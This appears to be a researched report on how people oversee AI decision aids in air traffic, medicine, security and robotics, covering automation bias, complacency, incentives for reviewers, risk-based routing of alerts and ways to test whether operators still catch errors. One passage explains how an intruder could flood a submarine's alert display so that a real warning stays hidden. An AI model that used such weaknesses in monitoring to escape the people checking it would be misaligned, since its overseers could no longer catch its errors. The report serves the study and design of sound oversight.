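Members of Congress objected to SMART from the start. In a letter covered by FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, a group of them said they had heard that some front-line safety staff got only a few days' notice of the launch and others got none. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes another letter, in which members asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety assessments and performance standards. They also asked why the FAA had started in the crowded airspace around Washington rather than somewhere simpler.

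Officials reply that they tested the system in phases and trained employees before expanding it, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Davis also reports that SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI, so the lawmakers' fear that it might "hallucinate", or invent facts as chatbots sometimes do, seems misplaced. But its forecasts can still be wrong, and since November one wrong forecast could influence plans at all 22 centres.

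The stronger objection is that the FAA expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. At a House hearing on 1 December, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said that validation with airlines was continuing and that the FAA had expanded SMART because aviation companies and others asked to try it on more routes. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that a congressman asked him which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready. Bedford pointed to a safety officer on the project and to SMART's separation from controllers' systems, but named no specific benchmarks.

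Keeping SMART separate from those systems limits the harm it can do directly, so expanding it early is less reckless than it would be for something like DIRC. But the expansion is not a good test unless the FAA decides in advance what result would count as failure. Otherwise, the FAA can present almost any number of successful reroutes as a reason to continue. Bedford said SMART could have helped planners route around a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Washington to divert. That claim also needs a test, such as a replay of that day.

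On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the stoppage lasted more than four hours, and CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* cites an estimate that 1.5 million passengers had their flights cancelled. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a project to replace old copper wiring, which he said had overwhelmed the network with data. The FAA and the developer say SMART had no part in the failure.

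Both have an interest in giving that explanation, but it is plausible. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, and the only sign of a connection is that the two events came three days apart. The lawmakers also asked what would happen if SMART itself failed, which is a better question. While SMART only supplements existing planning methods, traffic managers could presumably go back to them. That would become harder if airlines began scheduling more flights than people could manage without SMART.

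## What happens to people's judgement when the AI is wrong?

If SMART stopped working, traffic managers would at least know that they had to plan without it. A wrong answer is harder to deal with because the operator gets no sign that the system has failed. The operator then has to catch the error using their own judgement, and experiments show that seeing the wrong answer can distort that judgement.

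### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In a simulated remote-monitoring job, each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

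Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Participants saw this information alone or with one of three AI aids:

- a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. A loss of 100% means that the AI shifted their concern by as much as the difference in concern they would normally have between the two kinds of patient.

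Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction made little difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. A person should be most useful in these cases, but participants who saw a misleading prediction consistently got them wrong. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, rather than that they had stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to it.

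Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The researchers also chose cases where the AI performed well and cases where it performed poorly, so the results show how much harm a misleading prediction can do, but not how often one would appear on a real ward.

### Testing the person and the AI together

Morey and his co-authors conclude that organisations should test people and AI together before using a system in safety-critical work. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they also require the tests to cover the full range of AI performance. The results for good, middling and bad AI performance need to stay separate, because an average can hide a dangerous failure.

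Suppose an AI improves nurses' judgement by 60% in 95 cases out of 100 and worsens it by 108% in the other five. The average is a gain of almost 52%. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that, for one patient in 20, the nurses' judgement would have been much better without the AI. Testing the AI by itself would reveal the five errors but not whether a nurse would catch them.

The researchers also warn against fixing each failure that a test reveals and then declaring the system safe, since no test covers every situation and a fix can create new faults. They would rather help professionals recognise and recover from unexpected errors. They admit that joint tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of AI. An update that changes where the AI goes wrong could also make an earlier joint test outdated.

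A joint test has to record the AI's answers anyway, so with little extra work it can also provide the AI-alone score needed to check for synergy.

### Automation bias

Operators can miss an AI's error for several reasons, and each calls for different evidence. A nurse watching a remote monitor could fail in any of these ways:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator follows the AI against other evidence | The nurse sees a worrying heart rate but accepts a "low risk" rating |
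| Complacency | The operator checks the AI too rarely | The nurse is busy with other patients and never opens the chart |
| Vigilance loss | Attention fades during a long watch | The nurse is looking at the screen but misses the change |
| Skill loss | The operator can no longer do the task well unaided | The nurse notices the change but does not recognise what it means |

The Ohio State participants judged only ten cases, without a long period of monitoring or months of relying on the tool, so automation bias best fits their results.

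*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

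Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Yet their total score was higher:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
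|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These figures also allow a comparison between the students and the aid acting alone, although the experiment was not designed to make one. If the aid had pressed the buttons itself, it would have scored 88. The students corrected between five and six of its errors but failed on five events that it had handled correctly, so their oversight added less than one correct response in 100.

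On average, the students thought the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, so excessive trust does not fully explain the result.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. That error rate is much higher than a clinic would accept, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

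A more natural test gave a much lower figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. That is worrying for control rooms, where one large error can matter far more than several small ones.

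The bias may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Replacing the AI with a confident colleague might therefore not solve the problem.

### Complacency

An operator who never looks at the evidence cannot weigh it against the AI's answer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Participants knew that the software would miss some faults and that they had to catch those themselves.

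For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or about 56%. For the rest, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. People with variable software soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, but people with constant software caught far fewer, seemingly because consistency led them to stop checking. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

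The researchers switched the monitoring software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the others, so people used to dependable automation may remain at a disadvantage after it plainly fails.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that after about 20 minutes people were worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, and they detected failures very efficiently. Complacency is therefore partly a decision about where to direct attention. Someone with three tasks will tend to neglect the one that a machine usually does well, which may be sensible until the machine makes a serious mistake.

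*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly found that people put in less effort when the AI expressed confidence. This saves time if the confidence is justified, but it weakens the human check on errors the AI makes confidently.

In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to separate. Skitka's students may have missed events that the aid did not announce because they had stopped looking at the gauges, which would also be complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping problems of attention. It reports that both occur in novices and experts, and concludes that practice alone does not eliminate complacency.

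### Vigilance loss

Attention can also fade when an operator has nothing else to do and no reason to trust a machine. Unlike alert fatigue, this loss of vigilance can set in when almost nothing is happening. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing targets late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

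Monitoring automation can produce the same decline. Drivers in a simulated partially automated car grew worse at spotting hazards during a 40-minute drive, and they did worse when the task demanded more monitoring. Watching a system takes sustained effort even when it needs no help, and the drivers reported high workload and stress.

This seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had no other task. A likely reason is that the software in such experiments failed often. At 87.5% reliability, it missed two faults every ten minutes, so people had frequent practice at finding them. An operator who waits weeks for an error is more like Mackworth's observers, though the wait is far longer than two hours.

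### Skill loss

Even an attentive operator needs the skill to recognise an error, and that skill can weaken without use. The best direct measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The study compared procedures they performed *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

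After AI became available, the share of colonoscopies performed without it that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the later period. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. The result is a good reason to measure unaided skill elsewhere, but it does not prove that AI erodes that skill.

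Short breaks from a task seem to do little harm. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of manual and automated control and found no lasting loss when people took over again. The harm probably comes from months without practice.

Air traffic controllers have also reported complacency, overreliance on automation and declining manual skills, along with heavier workloads when automation failed. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for her doctorate at the University of Cape Town, and describes the results in allAfrica. Most of the controllers said that their automated systems did not work well together and that they used improvised workarounds, which had led to incidents such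 as aircraft flying too close to each other.

Respondents said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own organisations were already using it. People who don't know a system is in use will find it hard to check it properly.

The survey records what controllers believe about their skills, but nobody tested those skills. Hendrikse mentions that South African general aviation accidents rose by 69% in 2021–22, which prompted her to ask why new technology had not made flying safer. That figure is weak evidence against automation, because the comparison year fell during the pandemic, when many aircraft were grounded. Controllers' accounts of workarounds are more informative, because controllers are well placed to know which workarounds they use.

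### Why careful checking becomes more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", an economic problem that would exist even if operators never tired or lost their skills. As AI errors become rarer, a reviewer has less to gain from looking for them, so an employer has to pay more to make careful checking worthwhile (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

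Suppose a proper check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's effort and finds any error, while a quick glance finds none. The employer cannot see how hard the reviewer looked, so it pays a reward for each correct final answer. An uncaught error costs the employer $10,000.

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the reward by five percentage points. The reward has to be at least $40, because 5% of $40 is $2. For more accurate AI, the numbers change quickly:

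| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct answer | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $500 |
| 1% | $200 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $10 |

In every row, the check prevents more than $2 of losses, so it is worth the effort. But a diligent reviewer always gets the answer right, so the employer pays the reward every time. Once the error rate falls to 1%, motivating the reviewer to check costs the employer more than the check saves.

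*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem extends beyond simple rewards like this one. Under the paper's assumptions, any scheme that bases pay on whether final answers are correct needs ever larger payments as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Checking only a random sample of answers does not help, because an employer who audits one answer in ten has to make the reward for each audited answer ten times as large.

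Paying reviewers a bounty for each AI error they catch would avoid the rising cost in this example, since the average payment would stay at $2 per case. But with an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to check 1,000 cases, on average, to earn a single $2,000 payment, and few people would want to be paid that way. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors instead. If 2% of cases contained a planted error and reviewers earned $100 for each one they caught, checking a case would be worth an average of $2 to them, however accurate the AI was.

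The model fits people who label data for small payments better than it fits air traffic controllers, who want to prevent collisions and could lose their licences. A professional's conscience or fear of dismissal can partly replace a bonus as motivation. Still, the effort a task requires matters even when the incentives are modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

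Employers can respond to the paradox in ways that make sense for them but may surprise the public. According to Knowledge at Wharton, employers may delay adopting better AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures.

Cachon would prefer to direct human effort more selectively. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, he argues that knowing which tasks an AI handles reliably is itself a valuable skill. An AI that fails in predictable places therefore takes less effort to oversee than one that fails just as often but unpredictably.

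### When people reject good advice

A warning about automation bias can make operators too sceptical, which also reduces accuracy. Wharton Human AI Research describes an experiment by Alex Moehring and collaborators with hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average performance. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this kind of underuse more to people's overconfidence in themselves than to distrust of AI.

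Rejecting a machine's correct answer can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

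Kahn and colleagues also offer some evidence that training helps. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered within seconds, received advice and could then change their answers. On the easier images, where the features they needed were visible, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

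The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77% of the time, while the public were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of training.

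Other evidence on training is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but did not miss fewer problems when the automation gave no warning. A second crew member didn't help with either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions from a language model still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

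Experiencing the AI's actual errors may work better than receiving general warnings. Automation failures seem to change people's reliance more than a run of successes, and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues linked feedback on outcomes to better team results.

Some AI tools improve results despite automation bias. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. The programme improved overall even though its radiologists were probably still susceptible to wrong advice.

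### Is the operator still adding value?

How often an operator overrides the AI is hard to interpret by itself, because a rate near zero could mean that the AI is nearly perfect or that the operator has stopped checking it. Sánchez proposes tracking override rates and also testing how well operators perform without the AI, though nobody has yet shown that these measures predict safety.

A more direct test is to count how many AI errors the operator catches and how many correct answers they wrongly change. Natural errors may be too rare for this. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time and an operator reviews 100 cases a shift, they will see about 20 errors in 200 shifts. An employer could plant 20 in a few weeks, using a simulator or software that cancels any planted error the operator lets through. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and corrected mistakes from the past are a good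 source.

Twenty AI errors are enough for only a rough estimate of an operator's catch rate. If an operator catches 12, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. By the override condition, an operator with a 60% catch rate improves on a 99% accurate AI only if they wrongly change fewer than about six in 1,000 of its correct answers. With a 99.9% accurate AI, the limit is about six in 10,000.

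If an operator fails this test, comparing results under different conditions can help to find the reason. The employer can give the operator similar cases with and without the AI's answer, on busy and quiet shifts, and early and late in a watch:

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Catches errors without the AI's answer but misses them with it | Automation bias |
| Catches errors on quiet shifts but misses them when other tasks compete | Complacency |
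| Catches errors early in a watch but misses them later | Vigilance loss |
| Does worse without AI than in earlier unaided tests | Skill loss |

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews shows the pattern in the top row. Ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% working with the AI. They had the skill to find most of these cancers but used it less when the AI was involved.

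## How can oversight be arranged so that people catch what matters?

An operator who is good at catching the AI's errors will still miss most of them if they spend the shift reviewing the wrong cases. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats supervising many AI agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. The organisation has to choose which agents to scrutinise and set rules for when an agent must stop and ask a person.

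Operators also need enough time for each case they get. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that when people supervise several remote systems, the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. Giving each operator fewer cases may therefore help more than hiring more experienced operators.

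### Routing by risk and capacity

A system can route cases in three steps. It first estimates the risk of leaving a case to the AI, which is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the harm if nobody notices. It then estimates how many minutes the operator can spare. Finally, it chooses between letting the AI handle the case, asking the operator for a spot check or a full review, and passing the case to someone else. Some cases need a person whatever their estimated risk, because the law or a safety rule requires it.

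Suppose three alerts arrive together, and the AI wants to close them all. The figures are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary points.

| Alert | Chance the AI is wrong | Harm if missed | Expected harm | Full review | Spot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden malware on a key system | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Odd log-in on an office network | 20% | 50 | 10 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
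| Out-of-date antivirus file | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

If a full review finds every error, an operator with 14 free minutes can review the first two alerts and prevent 60 points of expected harm. An operator with three minutes can't fully review either, but spot-checking both would prevent 30 points if a spot check finds half of the errors. A system that sent people whatever the AI was least sure about would start with the antivirus file, where a mistake hardly matters.

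The chance that the AI is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. The AI's stated confidence may not help, since Xu and colleagues found their model about as confident when wrong as when right. The results of past checks may be a better guide. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that starts with no information about where the AI is reliable, learns which tasks most need human checking and directs a fixed amount of checking towards them.

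Scoring each case separately also fails when several AI agents wait for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show that the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. For example, suppose an operator answers one question a minute. Agent A has two minutes of other work before it needs its answer, and then loses 3 points for each minute it waits. Agent B can do nothing until it gets its answer, and loses 1 point for each minute it waits. The operator should answer B first, because A will still get its answer by the time it needs it.

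If agent C then joins in the same position as A, the best order becomes A, C, B. Answering B first would make either A or C a minute late, for a penalty of 3 points, while the penalty for leaving B until last is only 2.

Wang and colleagues tested a policy that accounts for such conflicts on 864 simulated cases. It cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask the operator. Their model assumes that the operator always answers correctly and is equally likely to be available regardless of past workload, so the reduction could be smaller in a real control room.

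### A design for submarines

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) starts from the fact that an operator's capacity changes during a watch. The operator is a submarine's fire control technician, who runs the combat system and, in this design, also watches a security display for nearly 1,000 devices. The display lists signs of malware alongside notices about printer software. Some alerts result from how the system was installed and will never clear.

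The design follows the same three steps:

1. **Risk.** Software scores each alert using signs such as the AI's confidence and the length of its written reasoning. Longer reasoning suggests a harder case and a longer review.
2. **Capacity.** Software estimates the crew's workload from data that the submarine already records. Workload counts as high if, for example, there is a torpedo in the water, the submarine is at periscope depth, it is tracking more than 15 contacts, or it has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour.
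3. **Choice.** The AI handles the alert and logs it, the operator checks the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, the operator audits all of the reasoning, or the crew sends the case to experts on shore. The last option is available only when the submarine can communicate.

In this form of adaptive automation, an alert needs a higher score to reach the operator as capacity falls. Other researchers have triggered such changes by measuring brain activity or heart rate, but Conklin and colleagues consider body sensors impractical on a submarine watch.

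In *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure*, Hauptman (2025) cites research in which teams performed much better when they could adjust the AI's autonomy. Giving the AI more autonomy can still leave people out of the loop, so after a busy hour a technician would need a summary of what the AI had done.

The submarine proposal is a design with no performance results. Its central claim is that data about the submarine's surroundings can predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues call this claim a hypothesis and say that the thresholds need calibration.

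The main danger is that the system hides alerts just when the operator is busiest. A submarine crew in a crowded shallow passage has little attention to spare, and an intrusion there could do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues try to address this by estimating exposure to attack separately from workload. When outside communications are active, the system lowers the score required to show an alert, even if the crew is busy.

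This design protects better against new attacks than old ones. Malware planted earlier may not need a live connection to do harm. During a torpedo evasion without communications, the design treats exposure as low and hides more of the low-value alerts. If the AI has wrongly scored the malware as trivial, the alert for it will be among those hidden.

Conklin and colleagues warn that attackers could influence the volume of alerts, yet they describe that volume as an input to the capacity estimate. If a flood of alerts makes the operator look overloaded, an intruder could deliberately create one to keep a real warning off the screen.

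The proposal requires the system to keep a record of every alert the AI handles, so that it can be audited later, and to send the operator occasional cases for compulsory review. It would also be sensible for the system to postpone low-risk alerts during busy periods, rather than close them, and to show them afterwards in order of risk. A few kinds of alert, such as malware on the weapons system, should probably reach the operator however heavy the workload is.

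### How many machines can one person supervise?

A common estimate comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, compare how long a robot can work before its performance drops too far with how long a person needs to put it right:

number of machines = 1 + (time a machine can be left alone / time each intervention takes)

If an inspection drone can fly alone for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, one operator can handle ten drones. While the operator helps one drone, the other nine can fly without help.

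An operator with ten such drones would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the fleet to seven.

Cummings and Mitchell also count how long a machine waits for attention and add this to the time each intervention takes. If each drone waits two minutes on average, the estimate becomes 1 + 9/(1 + 2), or four drones.

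In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them, and much less because they were busy with another drone. The estimate fell by 36% even when the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

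Operators struggled most with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. This suggests that a tool meant to help operators manage their attention can also take up that attention, though the comparison is tentative because only three people used each version of the display.

Researchers still use the basic formula. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of it to choose the size of its drone fleet, based on intervention times that ranged from about five seconds for launching a recharged drone to 51 seconds for replanning a route. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) similarly estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many robots might call for help at once.

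According to *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. By the formula, this ratio can work if each car drives without help for at least 42 times as long as an assistant takes to answer a request. The estimate fails badly, however, when many machines need help for the same reason.

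In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Even with 70 assistants free and each request taking one minute, the last car would have waited more than 20 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

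The formula also assumes that the machines do not get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrived could then have wasted time on cars that were still blocked.

### What different safeguards can catch

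Routing decides which cases people see. Organisations can add other safeguards, which catch different kinds of failure.

| Safeguard | What it should catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Errors that people accept once they have seen them | Several experiments |
| Evidence that is quick to verify | Invented or misread facts | Limited field experience |
| Random audits of cases the AI closed | Frequent errors that nobody sees | Simple statistics, weak for rare errors |
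| Planted test cases | Inattention and poor detection | Airport practice and experiments |
| Regular manual practice | Loss of skill | Mostly observational studies |
| Staged introduction | Problems that appear only in real use | Mostly individual cases |
| A tested way to stop and work without the AI | Failure of the whole system | Incidents where preparation was poor |

**Judging first.** The hybrid confirmation tree has the strongest evidence here, since it beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets. But the operator has to work through the whole case, which is too slow for every alert, so it best suits cases that routing selects for full review. It also helps little with AI agents that take many steps before producing an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch these agents' errors from the output alone and need to supervise them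 as they work.

It helps if operators can verify an AI's output quickly. The university analysts started using their AI companion regularly after it began to attach screenshots of its sources. Conklin and colleagues note that an AI's written reasoning often does not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a log entry or sensor reading that the operator can open directly is easier to trust.

**Random audits.** If an audit of *n* randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A clean audit of 300 cases leaves room for an error rate of 1%, which would mean 40 errors a day for an AI that closes 4,000 cases a day. Audits are good at revealing common errors and sudden changes, but they can easily miss a rare disaster. A submarine crew using the proposed design should audit the alerts hidden during busy periods separately, because an average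 over the whole voyage could conceal a high error rate in those hours.

**Planted test cases.** Airports insert pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, and tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one of these pictures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that real threats are too rare to give screeners regular feedback.

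Planting targets may also improve detection directly. People are less likely to report a target that appears in 2% of images than one that appears in 50%, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Planted threats make targets more common, and the experiments with probe trials found some such benefit. Planted AI errors might have the same effect in a control room.

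Planted errors can also reveal that a review does more harm than good. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI that rates teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Suppose they had replaced every output they objected to and fixed every real error they caught. By the override condition, they would have improved the results only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time.

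**Manual practice.** Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how a better AI can leave people less prepared to work without it. They simulated organisations that weigh the cost of practice against the harm from errors:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
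| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the better checker gives up routine practice because it rarely seems worthwhile. These figures come from a model rather than from real staff, but the incentive is realistic.

A rule can require practice even when practice looks like a waste of time. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual test.

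Gan and Gan would set the amount of practice by how well people must perform until help arrives. Suppose a team loses 10% of its skill each month without practice, and emergency training takes four months to have any effect. To stay above the minimum skill required until then, the team has to start about 37% above it.

An organisation can introduce an AI in stages, first recording its decisions without acting on them, then letting it handle a few kinds of case, and expanding its role only if it meets targets set in advance. This can still miss problems that depend on scale. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced its requests for human confirmation early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each stage should therefore include a simulated surge as large as the next stage might produce.

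*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to undo an AI agent's actions may not help if those actions are irreversible. Stopping can also cause harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A stop procedure therefore has to leave the system in a safe state. A driverless car, for example, has to stop somewhere out of the way.

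People also need to rehearse the procedure. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), safety expert Philip Koopman recommends that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A control room could switch off its AI during a quiet shift, with extra staff on hand, to see how much work people can handle without it.

During a real failure, operators can temporarily tolerate more false alarms in order to catch more errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the less practised organisation catches 21.5% of errors when the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 50.6% when it is raised to 20%. Following up the extra alarms takes time, so this works best when the organisation can also postpone some of its work.

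### What to measure

An organisation can judge its arrangements by keeping four measures:

- **Errors caught per hour of review** shows whether people are spending their attention on the right cases.
- **Wrong overrides** reduce the benefit of the errors caught, so both belong in the same calculation.
- **Time to decision** runs from the first sign of a problem to the decision. The organisation should also record how many decisions came too late to work, and score those as failures.
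- **Results against AI alone on the same cases** show whether the team is better than the AI would have been without it.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 100 wrong. Operators in one control room spend two minutes reviewing each case. Operators in another review only the 500 riskiest cases, which contain 60 of the errors, and spend ten minutes on each. In both rooms, operators wrongly override 1% of the correct decisions they review.

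| | AI alone | Review every case | Review the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 0 | 333 | 83 |
| AI errors caught | 0 | 50 | 42 |
| Errors caught per hour | – | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 | 99 | 4 |
| Errors remaining | 100 | 149 | 62 |

When operators review every case, they catch the most AI errors but get the worst results, because they also have many more chances to change a correct answer. A count of caught errors doesn't include those changes.

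Errors caught per hour can also fall because a better AI makes fewer errors, so the organisation should read this figure alongside the results on planted cases.

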